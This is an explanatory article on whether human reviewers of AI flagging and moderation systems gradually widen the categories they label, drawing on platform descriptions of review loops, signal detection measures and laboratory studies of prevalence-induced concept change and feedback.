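# Do human reviewers of AI flagging systems widen the category they police?

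## How reviewers, labels and a flagging system affect one another

A flagging system is a classifier that picks out items for people to check or for software to act on. The items may be social media posts, medical scans, card payments or transcripts of conversations with an AI model. Reviewers decide whether each flagged item belongs to the target category, which is whatever the operator wants to find, such as hate speech, cancer cells or fraud. In many systems, engineers then train the next version of the classifier on the reviewers' decisions, so a change in how reviewers understand the category can change what the classifier flags.

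Reviewers may gradually count more things as hits. After some months, a moderator might mark as hateful a comment she would have let through in her first week. If her verdicts become training data, the retrained classifier will flag more such comments, and the category may stay wider after she leaves. No published study appears to have re-tested the reviewers of a live flagging system on the same items over months. Most of the evidence therefore comes by analogy from laboratory experiments and from fields such as medicine and exam marking, where people have applied the same categories for decades.

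### The review loop

Social media companies have described the loop in some detail. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) defines a policy as a set of rules in ordinary language about what a platform prohibits, and a verdict as the result of applying a policy to an item. Items awaiting a verdict form the review queue.

The classifier first estimates how likely each item is to belong to the target category. Other software then uses that estimate to choose an action. Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, for example, describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human team. Meta orders the review queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast people are sharing the item and how likely it is to be a violation. YouTube allows automated decisions only where its systems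 have high confidence, and in most cases a trained reviewer looks at the flagged content before the company acts.

The reviewer's verdict then becomes a label. Meta trains its technology on every decision its reviewers make, and YouTube continuously supplies most of its systems with data from human reviews, millions of data points in all. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, reviewers also mark which policy an item violates, and those marks feed the algorithms that search for harmful content. Meta calls this arrangement a "human-technology feedback loop".

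OpenAI's paper *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of one such loop, which the company used to build its moderation classifier. The team drew a large random sample of production traffic, scored it with their latest model and chose a small part of it for labelling. They picked some items at random, some that scored above a threshold for a category, and some that scored near 0.5, where the model was least certain. Annotators labelled these items, the team added them to the training data, and the retrained model scored the next sample.

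The team also checked the labels. For each category, auditors re-labelled ten items that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model rated above 50%, and the team treated the auditors' answers as correct. The team also trained two models on separate halves of the data and had each score the other half. Auditors examined some of the items where model and label disagreed, and if more than 30% of those were mislabelled, all the disputed items were labelled again. Both checks are good at finding labels that stand out from the rest, but they would probably miss a shift that annotators and auditors shared, because it would affect the auditors' answers and both halves of the data.

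A classifier learns what counts as abuse only from its labels. *Machine Teaching* (2017) points out that traditional machine learning assumes that the target concept is fixed and that the labels define it. If reviewers start to apply the labels differently, a classifier trained on the new labels will change to match, and its measured accuracy can stay high as long as the test labels have changed too.

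Reviewers still influence a flagging system when AI makes more of the decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the new systems consistently outperform the old ones in tests. People still write the policies and train the models, and Meta compares each new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. Each new system is therefore judged partly by where those reviewers draw the boundary at the time of the comparison.

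### Boundary drift and its look-alikes

Few target categories are sharply defined. Comments range from mildly rude to openly threatening, and a reviewer who must answer yes or no has to choose a cutoff. The concept boundary is the point on such a scale above which the reviewer says an item belongs to the category. The scale can measure severity or resemblance to a typical case.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, a reviewer marks comments above 60 as abusive in January and comments above 50 in June. An unchanged comment at 55 goes from acceptable to abusive. This is boundary drift if the boundary moved gradually, in one direction, and without any decision to change the rules. The category widens when the boundary moves down the scale and narrows when it moves up.

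Operators see label drift, which is any change over time in the frequency or meaning of labels, but seldom the boundary itself. A rising share of "yes" verdicts has several possible causes, and the usual vocabulary of machine learning separates only some of them. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes virtual drift from actual drift. In virtual drift, the mix of items, P(X), changes while the probability of a label Y for a given item X, P(Y|X), stays the same. In actual drift, P(Y|X) changes. Boundary drift is actual drift, but so is a change caused by a new rule, so this distinction doesn't separate the two. Li and colleagues add that earlier research on concept drift has not adequately addressed drift in manual labelling, which they connect with the nature of the task and the annotators' cognitive state.

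A deliberate rule change can look like reviewer drift to someone who sees only the violation rate. In early 2025 YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling, and its change log says this slightly raised the Violative View Rate, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. The dated log entry rules out drift as the full explanation. In *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, a guide from the financial data company Bloomberg, Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020) separate "updates" to labelling guidelines, which clarify a rule and leave old labels valid, from "modifications", which contradict existing guidance and can make old labels wrong. They advise giving every change an effective date so that project managers know which labels to repair.

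Several recent systems include tools for that repair. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes keeping numbered versions of each policy and periodically relabelling older items so that figures remain comparable. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) recomputes a label automatically where the new definition clearly determines it and sends ambiguous records to people. *Case as Judge* (2026) uses a similarity search to find stored cases that a new policy might affect, and moderators then revise the labels on those cases.

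It can still be hard to tell a rule change from drift. Markov and colleagues held regular calibration sessions on ambiguous cases and rewrote their instructions afterwards. This is sensible and makes labels more consistent, but a long series of small clarifications, each harmless, could move a boundary some distance without anyone having decided to move it.

Reviewers also apply a label more often when more of the incoming items deserve it. In comment moderation, *No Time Like the Present* (2022) treats this kind of drift as likelier than a change in what moderators consider abusive, since the language and targets of abuse keep changing. Routine monitoring may not distinguish the two. Tseng and colleagues, for instance, define data drift as a slow change in the distribution of labels or of the data's features, so an alarm based on that definition would go off in either case. Showing reviewers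 the same items again removes the ambiguity. An item that has a fixed reference label and is shown again for this purpose is called an anchor item.

**Random inconsistency.** People who label the same item twice often disagree with themselves, and this is noise unless the changes consistently go in one direction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in papers on natural language processing, tested two annotators with 80 hidden repeats each. One annotator kept 61 labels and the other kept 67. The first changed labels into "annoying" three times and out of it four times, a nearly even split. The second made two changes into "annoying" and none out of it. For papers from 2026, the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, but stayed flat within each batch. Two changes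 in 80 repeats are too few to show whether a change in the annotator's standard caused the rise, and a test of this size could easily miss a modest drift.

Random variation in scores can look like progress. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time. Each annotator's second scores correlated only moderately with their first, but the two annotators agreed with each other much more than before, with a correlation of 0.678. The scores changed most on the texts where the annotators had initially disagreed most. Chance alone would produce some of that change, because very large disagreements usually come partly from random error that is unlikely to recur.

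New reviewers misread guidelines, and their labels change as they improve. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people look for 20 techniques of social influence in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, worked for two weeks on about 174 others and then labelled the original 30 again from scratch. The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average only 65% of the assignments stayed the same. Within a month, labels for "Liking" fell by 25.2% and those for "Labeling" rose by 46.4%, and the most common substitution was "Labeling" for "Liking". An operator tracking only the total would have missed these shifts, which were visible only in the counts for individual techniques.

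Markiewicz and colleagues think the annotators were learning to replace broad, intuitive labels with more specific ones. They offer some evidence. A language model matched the main set's labels slightly better when given 30 examples from the second round than when given 30 from the first (an overlap score of 0.536 against 0.521). But the same annotators had labeled the main set in the weeks between the two rounds, after a calibration session that followed the first. If their standard had simply shifted early and then stayed the same, the second-round labels would also fit the main set better. Because the study had no independent answer key, it is hard to tell learning from a drift that the whole group shares.

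### Measuring a reviewer's sensitivity and criterion

Where reference labels do exist, signal detection theory can separate a reviewer's skill from the reviewer's readiness to say yes. Psychologists developed it for experiments in which people had to detect a faint signal in noise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes each item as producing a value on an internal scale, such as how loud a tone seems or how guilty a defendant appears. Targets produce higher values on average than non-targets, but the two distributions overlap. The person says yes whenever the value exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion.

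Two proportions describe the results. The hit rate H is the share of targets to which the reviewer says yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of non-targets to which the reviewer says yes. From these come two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, and it is 0 for someone who cannot tell targets from non-targets. The measure c is the criterion's position relative to the neutral point, where the two distributions cross. It is positive for someone who leans towards answering no and negative for someone who leans towards yes.

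A hypothetical reviewer starts with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16. Then z(H) is 0.99 and z(F) is −0.99, which gives a d′ of about 1.99 and a c of 0. Some months later, on the same items, the reviewer has H = 0.93 and F = 0.31. Then z(H) is 1.48 and z(F) is −0.50, which gives a d′ of about 1.97 and a c of about −0.49. The reviewer tells the two kinds of item apart about as well as before but is much readier to say yes. Someone who looked only at the hit rate would see its rise from 84% to 93% as an improvement.

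A widening boundary should lower c, the measure of response bias, and leave d′, the measure of sensitivity, unchanged. Learning to apply the rule should mainly raise d′. More random inconsistency should lower it, because a cut-off that varies from item to item makes responses to targets and non-targets more alike. The distinction between bias and sensitivity affects which remedies work. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because they become more inclined to say no, and the remedies that work for that would fail if they were losing sensitivity instead.

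These measures have two limits for studying drift. First, they need reference labels, which for a category such as hate speech are themselves somebody's earlier judgments. A fall in c therefore shows movement away from the old standard but does not show which standard is better. Second, the measures depend on the items. Suppose non-targets become more provocative and move half a standard deviation closer to the targets, while the first reviewer's cut-off stays where it was. The hit rate remains 0.84, but the false-alarm rate rises to 0.31 and c falls to −0.25, although the reviewer has not changed. d′ also drops, to about 1.5, which is a clue that the items have changed. Comparing c across months is therefore safe only on the same or very similar items.

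Response bias leaves d′ unaffected only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equality of the standard deviations as especially doubtful. Testing it requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no verdicts, which is a reason to ask reviewers now and then how sure they are. Where targets are rare and samples small, a reviewer may have a hit rate of exactly 1 or a false-alarm rate of exactly 0, for which z is infinite. *Mistaking imagination for reality* applies a common correction, adding 0.5 to the count concerned.

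### How the pipeline sets the prevalence that reviewers see

Reviewers judge what is in their queue, where the prevalence of targets (their share of all items) can be very different from their prevalence on the platform. The following figures are illustrative.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 items, 1% are targets. A classifier that catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other items will flag 900 targets and 1,980 non-targets. If all of these go to reviewers, nearly a third of the queue consists of targets. If the operator automatically removes the highest-scoring items, made up of 700 clear targets and 20 non-targets, reviewers are left with 200 targets among 2,160 items. If the number of targets on the platform then falls by half, perhaps because offenders have given up, the classifier flags 450 targets and 1,990 non-targets. Automatic removal takes out 350 of those targets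 and 20 of the non-targets, leaving reviewers with 100 targets among 2,070 items.

| Set of items | Targets | Non-targets | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Review queue, no automatic removal | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 | 31% |
| Review queue after automatic removal | 200 | 1,960 | 2,160 | 9% |
| Same queue after targets halve | 100 | 1,970 | 2,070 | 5% |

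Real pipelines can raise or lower the share of targets among the items reviewers see. When Markov and colleagues compared their selection method with random sampling, 3.4% of the random items received at least one undesired label, against about 40% of the items the method had chosen. The classifier had made targets more than ten times as common in the annotators' material as in the traffic it came from. At Meta, reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on content that users had reported, much of it clearly harmless or of low severity. The company now uses technology to handle obvious and repeated violations and gives people the ambiguous cases. This removes both clearly harmless and clearly violating items from the queue, and whether the prevalence of violations rises or falls depends on which kind it removes more of.

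Automatic removal also changes the kind of target that remains. The classifier was less sure of the 200 targets left in the example, so they are probably milder or harder to interpret than the 700 it removed. Reviewers may then base their idea of a typical violation on borderline cases.

Prevalence also affects the labels. In the 31% queue, the invented reviewer from the signal detection example would say yes to about 1,073 items with the original criterion and about 1,451 with the lower one, an increase of 35%. In the 5% queue, the same change would raise the number from about 399 to about 704, an increase of 76%, and nearly all the additional yes verdicts would fall on items that counted as non-targets under the old standard. (This assumes equal sensitivity in both queues, which is generous because the 5% queue contains the harder cases.) A modest change of criterion can therefore change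 the next training set far more when targets are scarce.

Two effects from psychology predict opposite shifts in reviewers' criterion. In prevalence-induced concept change, people widen a category when its instances become rare. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss more targets when targets are rare. When reviewers who used to read random samples start reading items selected by a classifier, the share of targets in what they read rises from 1% to 31%, and the first effect, applied in reverse, would predict a narrower category. Adding automatic removal lowers that share from 31% to 9%, so the first effect would then predict a wider category, although nothing on the platform has changed. The low-prevalence effect predicts the opposite in each case. Retraining the classifier on the reviewers' verdicts may alter the queue again, since it will then select different items. The expected direction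 of drift therefore depends on the pipeline, and a category's prevalence on the platform is a poor guide to it.

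## Dots, faces and ethics proposals: categories that widen when targets become rare

The best-known evidence that people widen a category when its instances become rare comes from seven studies with students at Harvard University. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) had each student judge a long series of items while they changed the share of targets. They could then compare each student's early and late answers to the same or closely matched items. No such comparison is available for the reviewers of live flagging systems.

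### The seven studies

In Study 1, 21 students each judged 1,000 coloured dots that ranged from very purple to very blue. The researchers excluded a 22nd student, who had a medical problem during the session. Each dot appeared for half a second, then a question mark replaced it and the student pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". The researchers split the range of colours into a purple half and a blue half. For the stable-prevalence control group, 50% of the dots came from the blue half throughout. For the other group, the blue half supplied 50% of the first 200 dots, then 40%, 28% and 16% of the next three sets of 50, and 6% of the rest.

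The control group answered almost identically in the first and last 200 trials. Students in the other group called dots from the middle of the range blue more often at the end than at the start, but their labels for very purple and very blue dots did not change.

Levari and colleagues show this shift in graphs, without a figure for any single colour. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) gives one from a repeat of the task with 800 dots. It reports how young adults who saw blue dots become rare judged a dot about a third of the way from purple to blue. At first 19% judged it to be blue, and in the last 200 trials 73% did. The researchers picked this dot as an illustration, and judgments of dots nearer the ends of the range changed much less.

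Levari and colleagues could not calculate d′ and c, because there is no correct answer about where purple ends and blue begins. Instead, they fitted a logistic regression and tested whether the relation between a dot's colour and the answer changed more over the session in one group than in the other. It did, with an interaction coefficient of 12.5 (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 16.1). But this coefficient is a poor measure of how far the boundary moved, because it reflects a change in the steepness of the curve that relates colour to answers. If the boundary slid along the scale and the curve kept its shape, the coefficient would be zero. The graphs and percentages are a better guide to the size of the effect.

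The other six studies varied the conditions and the material.

| Study | Items each person judged | People in the analysis | Share of targets | Variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 dots | 21 | 50% to 6% | Basic design | "Blue" widened |
| 2 | 1,000 dots | 39 | 50% to 6% | Warning that blue dots would become rarer | "Blue" widened |
| 3 | 800 dots | 91 | 50% to 6% | Instruction to be consistent, with or without a bonus | "Blue" widened in every group with falling prevalence |
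| 4 | 800 dots | 37 | 50% to 6% | Gradual or abrupt fall | "Blue" widened about equally |
| 5 | 1,000 dots | 22 | 6% to 50% | Rising prevalence | "Blue" narrowed |
| 6 | 800 faces | 48 | 50% to 6% | Judgments of threat | "Threat" widened |
| 7 | 240 research proposals | 84 | 33% to 4% | Judgments of ethics | "Unethical" widened |

In Study 2, the researchers told students in the falling-prevalence group that they would see fewer blue dots over time, but the students still widened the category. Telling reviewers that violations have become rarer therefore probably won't, by itself, stop them from doing the same.

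Study 3 tested instructions and money. One group was told to do their best to respond the same way if they saw a dot again. Another group was told the same and offered a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants. The category widened in both groups. The coefficient was 22.0 for students given no instruction, 27.8 for those given only the instruction, and 15.3 for those also offered the bonus, about 30% lower than with no instruction. There is no obvious reason why asking for consistency would make people less consistent. The 91 students were spread over four groups, so chance is a likelier explanation, and it may also explain the apparent benefit of payment. The bonus was small, and most participants could not win it.

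In Study 4, the share of blue dots shown to one group fell from 50% to 6% in a single step. That group's boundary for blue moved about as much as it did for students who saw a gradual fall. The share of targets in a review queue can fall just as suddenly when an operator switches on automatic removal.

In Study 5, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50% instead of falling, and students became less likely to call a dot in the middle of the range blue. Fatigue or a growing habit of pressing one key can't easily explain a shift that reverses when prevalence rises.

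In Study 6, the researchers blended threatening and unthreatening computer-generated faces into a series of 60 and asked students whether each person was a threat. When threatening faces became rare, the students counted more of the intermediate faces as threats.

Study 7 comes closest to content review, because the items were short texts and the question was whether to allow them. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected proposals for experiments on people. To place the proposals on a scale, the researchers had first paid 361 US residents to rate 381 of them, then kept the 273 on which the ratings varied least. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. After clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

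This shift was smaller than the one for dots. When Devine and colleagues repeated the ethics task, young adults' rejections of one borderline proposal rose from 33% to 50%. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* reports the same pattern in judgments of mental illness, again with small effects.

### Range-frequency theory

One explanation is that people judge an item by comparing it with the others they have seen. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory in the 1960s to describe such comparisons. A judgment J is a weighted average of two quantities:

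J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is the item's position in the range between the lowest and highest values the person has seen. F is its rank, the share of recent items that fall below it. The weight w lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that colour runs from 0 (very purple) to 1 (very blue), that w is 0.5 and that a person says "blue" when J exceeds 0.5. If all colours are equally common, a dot at 0.45 has a range value of 0.45 and a rank of 0.45, because 45% of dots are less blue. J is therefore 0.45, and the person says "not blue". If 94% of dots instead come from the lower half of the scale, spread evenly across it, the range value is still 0.45. But nine-tenths of the dots in that half are less blue than this one, so its rank rises to 0.94 × 0.9, or about 0.85. J rises to about 0.65, and the person says "blue".

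The boundary in this example moves from 0.5 to about 0.35, and every dot between those two values changes its label. A dot at 0.1 scores 0.14 in the new stream and stays "not blue", while a dot at 0.9 scores 0.94 and stays "blue". This matches Study 1, in which only the dots in the middle changed. The score that a given dot receives has changed while the person's cut-off on the internal scale has stayed the same, so an instruction to keep the same standard might not help.

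The theory also suggests a way to cancel the effect. If the few remaining blue dots are much bluer than before, the range stretches upwards and a dot at 0.45 is lower in it. In the example, stretching the top of the scale from 1 to 3 would cut the dot's range value to 0.15. Its rank would stay at 0.85, and J would fall back to just under 0.5. Levari tested this idea in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022). *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reports that, in this test, extending the range of the rarer category as it became rarer reduced or eliminated the shift. This is stronger support than a good fit to existing data, because Levari changed the quantity the theory identifies and the judgments changed as predicted.

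The result suggests that reviewers' boundaries in a flagging system depend on which targets disappear from the queue as well as how many. If automatic removal means that the worst item reviewers still see scores 0.8 where it used to score 1, the range value of an item at 0.45 rises from 0.45 to 0.56. Its rank also rises, because fewer items lie above it. Both changes tend to widen the category. Leaving or adding a few severe cases in the queue might counteract this, but no one appears to have tried it with working reviewers, and severe material harms the people who must read it.

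### Carry-over from one judgment to the next

When people categorise a series of items, each answer depends partly on what came just before. This offers a second explanation, one that doesn't require people to have a sense of the whole range. Hampton (2017), in *Perceptual contrast and response assimilation in sequential categorization without feedback*, used pictures of animals and faces to separate two such effects. Contrast pushed each judgment away from the previous item, and assimilation meant that people tended to repeat their previous response.

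In *Sequential choice effects predict prevalence-induced concept change* (2018), Robert Wilson built both effects into a model and applied it to the data from the Harvard studies. Devine and colleagues give the model's equation. The probability that a person puts item t in the target category is

p = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(β₀ + β_f f + β_F F + β_C C))

Here f is the current item's value on the scale, F is a weighted sum of past items and C is a weighted sum of past responses. (F is not the rank from the previous formula.) More recent items and responses count more, and two further parameters set how quickly their influence fades. The β terms are weights, and β₀ is the person's general readiness to say yes. If bluer dots have higher values, contrast makes β_F negative, and a tendency to repeat answers makes β_C positive.

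A long run of purple dots makes the next dot look bluer, but the "not blue" answers given during that run make another "not blue" more likely. An example with invented weights shows how far the second effect can offset the first. Colour runs from −0.5 to 0.5, F and C are simple averages, and "blue" answers are coded as 1 and "not blue" as −1. β₀ is 0, β_f is 10, β_F is −6 and β_C is 1. When both halves of the range are equally common, F and C are about 0 and the person calls a dot exactly in the middle blue half of the time. When 94% of dots come from the purple half, F drops to −0.22, which adds 1.32 to the sum. If 80% of recent answers were "not blue", C is −0.6, which subtracts 0.6. The person now calls the middle dot blue 67% of the time. For someone more inclined to repeat answers, with β_C at 2, the figure is only 53%.

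Wilson found that these effects operate even when prevalence stays constant. In a balanced stream they roughly cancel out over time, because blue and purple dots follow each other in random order. When prevalence falls, they push mostly in one direction. Wilson could therefore estimate the effects from people who saw no change in prevalence and use the estimates to predict how far the category would widen for people who saw prevalence fall. An operator might similarly be able to estimate how susceptible reviewers are before prevalence changes, using their past verdicts and the order in which they saw the items, provided the items have a severity score from some other source.

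It is difficult to choose between the two explanations by how well they fit the data. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, Mühlbauer replicated the colour shift in two experiments and found that its size and time course could be predicted by both range-frequency theory and criterion-setting theory, in which recent trials keep adjusting a person's cut-off. In a separate task, people judged how similar colours were without naming any category, and their judgments also changed when 90% of the colours came from one side of the boundary. The mix of colours therefore seems to affect how colours look, or at least how people compare them, and not just how readily people give a particular response.

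Neither explanation establishes how long the shift lasts. Albrecht and Spektor point out that the shift could be a lasting change in the category or a temporary effect of the recent context. If it is temporary, a reviewer might return to her old boundary after a weekend or some time on a different queue, but the labels she gave before then would remain in the training data.

The classifier would probably not widen the category by itself. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare, with labels that followed a fixed rule. On a test set where 16% of items belonged to that category, the network identified only 61% of them and almost never placed other items in the category. It had shifted towards the common category, as models trained to minimise errors tend to do. In a real system, this tendency could offset some of the widening caused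 by reviewers' labels.

### Who shows the effect, and for what

Older adults changed their boundaries less than younger adults. Devine and colleagues gave the dot task and the ethics task to 60 people with an average age of 22 and 60 with an average age of 70. The older group's "blue" answers for the dot a third of the way to blue rose from 30% to 58%, about half the increase in the younger group. In the ethics task, the older group showed no statistically significant shift, and the difference between the age groups was significant.

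Devine and colleagues considered two reasons. In Wilson's model, older people appeared more inclined to repeat their earlier answers, which should keep a boundary from shifting. But the average difference was small (0.69 against 0.65 for β_C) and appeared only for dots, so it does not explain the ethics result. The second reason is that older people answered more slowly, by about 0.2 seconds per dot and 2.4 seconds per proposal. Slower answers may weaken carry-over by putting more time between items, or they may reflect greater care. Wilson had already noted that the Harvard effect was smallest for the research proposals, where students also responded most slowly. Professional reviewers who spend several minutes on a transcript may therefore drift less than students who judge a dot every second or two, but this comparison across tasks is weak evidence because dots and proposals differ in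 many other ways.

Confidence may also affect how much a category widens. In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Ammalainen and Eppinger had 81 people sort fictional characters into two kinds. For one group, the share of the target kind dropped from 50% to 10%. People who had been more confident before the drop made fewer false alarms after it. Ammalainen and Eppinger suggest that confidence in the original category protects against the shift. But people who could tell the characters apart more easily would also have been more confident and made fewer mistakes, so the correlation alone does not show that confidence reduced the false alarms.

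Results for judgments of bodies are mixed. In *Changes in the prevalence of thin bodies bias young women's judgments about body size* (2022), Devine, Germain and colleagues showed 419 young women computer-generated images of women's bodies and asked whether each was overweight. For one group, the share of thin bodies rose from 50% to 94%. These women became more likely than those who saw a constant mix to judge bodies of intermediate size overweight. A later study of young men, which Albrecht and Spektor cite, found that judgments shifted when the prevalence of muscular bodies changed but not when the prevalence of thin bodies did. They take this as a sign that learned social expectations affect where the shift occurs.

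Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats recent psychology experiments, later reran the women's study with 201 participants and did not find the effect. The interaction coefficient was 0.53 (95% confidence interval −0.38 to 1.43), compared with 3.85 in the original. But Clearer Thinking advised against treating this as strong evidence that the effect does not exist, because its replication had copied a design flaw from the original.

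The flaw was where the original researchers drew the line between "thin" and "overweight" images. They put it at a body mass index (BMI) of about 20, where they expected judgments to be most uncertain, but participants were most divided over images with a BMI between about 23 and 32. All of those images were in the "overweight" set, which became rare, so participants hardly saw the images that would reveal a shift in judgment. In the last 200 trials of the replication, women in the changing-prevalence group saw the image with a BMI of 23.35 a total of 51 times in 20,000 presentations. The Harvard dot studies did not have this problem, because most of the ambiguous colours were in the purple half, which became more common.

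In both studies, the raw percentage of "overweight" judgments for that image was higher in the changing-prevalence group than in the stable group. In the last 200 trials of the original, women judged it overweight 25% of the time in the changing-prevalence group and 10% in the stable group. The figures in the replication were 16% and 11%, and with 51 presentations a gap of that size could easily be chance.

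Low statistical power cannot be the whole explanation. If the replication were only imprecise, its confidence interval would be wide and include the original estimate, but the two studies' intervals are far apart. Clearer Thinking also observed that noise in answers to the largest bodies, which were rarely shown, affected the fitted curves. This could distort the coefficient in either study, so the flaw weakens the original finding too. Although 419 women took part in the original study, its evidence about the 23.35 image in the changing-prevalence group at the end of the task comes from 80 presentations.

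A test of reviewers could fail in the same way. If every anchor item is either an obvious violation or obviously harmless, reviewers will give each one the same label in January and June, even if the boundary between the two categories has moved a long way. The test needs anchor items that reviewers already disagree on, and each has to come up often enough to give a stable percentage.

### From students to professional reviewers

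The Harvard studies show that a change in prevalence can move a boundary within a single session. Judging 240 proposals at about five seconds each takes around 20 minutes, but reviewers work for months, and the laboratory results can't be extrapolated linearly to that period. Longer exposure could move the boundary further, or the shift could level off as reviewers adapt to the new mix. Breaks and changes of queue might undo the shift.

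The students also had no written policy, and nobody told them what made a face threatening or a proposal unethical. A moderation policy might require a threat to name a target and describe physical harm, and a reviewer can check for both. This should leave less room for drift, but some remains because policies also contain words such as "severe" or "credible", which are matters of degree, as "blue" is. None of the seven studies compared people who had a detailed rule with people who did not.

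Each student decided alone. In a review team, discussion could keep boundaries steady if some members worked on queues with a different mix of items or remembered how the team used to decide. But if everyone had been reading the same queue, their boundaries might all have moved together.

Finally, nobody corrected the students' answers. Reviewers may hear about their mistakes from audits, appeals or senior staff, although often late and only for a small sample of decisions. Correction could change the direction of the effect as well as its size. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes earlier work in which low prevalence made people more or less willing to say yes, depending partly on whether they got feedback after each answer.

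## Baggage, fractures and blood cells: how feedback reverses the shift

The Harvard students widened their categories when targets became rare, but in most earlier experiments people had done the opposite. In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. When the share of bags containing a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, people missed a much larger share of the weapons, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. The main cause was a higher criterion, which made them less likely to call an ambiguous object a weapon.

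*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across many tasks, lowering prevalence alone has raised miss rates from about 10% to 30 or 40%. In a hospital study covered by WBUR (2011), radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers in their clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% when they read all 100 test cases in one sitting, half of them cancers. The test set contained many difficult cases, so 30% is not their usual miss rate. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, since a false alarm in the clinic has consequences for a patient.

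People may miss a rare target because they look at it and decide it doesn't qualify, or because they stop searching before they reach it. Only the first involves the concept boundary. A moderator who reads a one-line comment has little to search, but someone who checks a long transcript can miss a violation by skimming, even if her idea of a violation hasn't changed.

### The same task with and without feedback

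The baggage and dot experiments differed in many ways, including whether people learned if their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested whether this feedback mattered in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. The team included Wolfe as well as Levari, the lead author of the Harvard studies.

The researchers recruited 60 people online and analysed the results of 51. Each person judged 600 coloured dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 without it, and the order varied between people. In each set, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the colour range. The share then dropped to 10% for the other 400 dots, without announcement. The feedback treated the midpoint of the range as the dividing line between blue and not blue.

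Without feedback, people called more of the dots blue after the drop, as the Harvard students had, but with feedback they called fewer dots of every colour blue. The criterion, c, therefore moved in opposite directions in the two conditions, while d′ stayed largely unchanged.

When blue dots became rare, people's judgments drifted away from the answer key, even though the key stayed the same and they got feedback after every dot. They also began to reject some plainly blue dots, which a small shift in the boundary would not explain. Lyu and colleagues suggest that haste may be part of the reason, because people answered slightly faster when blue dots were rare.

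A second experiment replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from bumpy ("Kiki") to rounded ("Bouba"). The 48 participants read descriptions of both types and saw examples before they started. When Boubas became rare, people who were getting feedback narrowed the category. People who started without feedback widened it despite having read the descriptions, which is some evidence that a written definition does not prevent widening. However, a description of an invented shape is much looser than a moderation policy.

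The order of the two conditions mattered more for shapes than for dots. People who first judged shapes with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped, and kept roughly the cautious standard they had reached by the end of the feedback condition. With dots, earlier feedback also made people more reluctant to say "blue", but the category still widened when blue dots became rare.

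Lyu and colleagues ruled out several other explanations in control experiments. The direction of the shift did not depend on the colours, whether the dots had a texture, whether people saw examples first, or whether they pressed a key for both answers or only for targets.

### What people notice about their own answers

Lyu and colleagues propose that people try to behave the same way before and after prevalence changes. Without feedback, they can notice only how often they say yes, but feedback also lets them see which mistakes they are making.

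The hypothetical reviewer from the signal detection example, who has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, shows how these two kinds of information conflict. She applies the same standard in both columns.

| Per 100 items | 50% targets | 10% targets |
|---|---|---|
| Yes answers | 50 | 23 |
| Misses | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 8 | 14 |

If she gets no feedback, she may notice that she now says yes about half as often as before, conclude that she has become too strict, and start accepting more borderline items as targets. If she gets feedback, she will learn that nearly all her mistakes are false alarms and may become stricter.

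The second adjustment can produce many misses. Suppose her d′ stays at 1.99 and she raises her criterion until she makes as many misses as false alarms in the 10% stream. Her c rises from 0 to about 0.72, and she makes about four mistakes of each kind per 100 items. Since only ten of those items are targets, her miss rate rises from 16% to 39%. Her total number of mistakes falls by half, so the change looks like an improvement to her.

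*False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) supports this part of the explanation. The researchers misled participants into thinking they had missed more targets than they had, and participants then found more of the rare targets. Participants also made more false alarms, as one would expect if they were trying to balance misses and false alarms.

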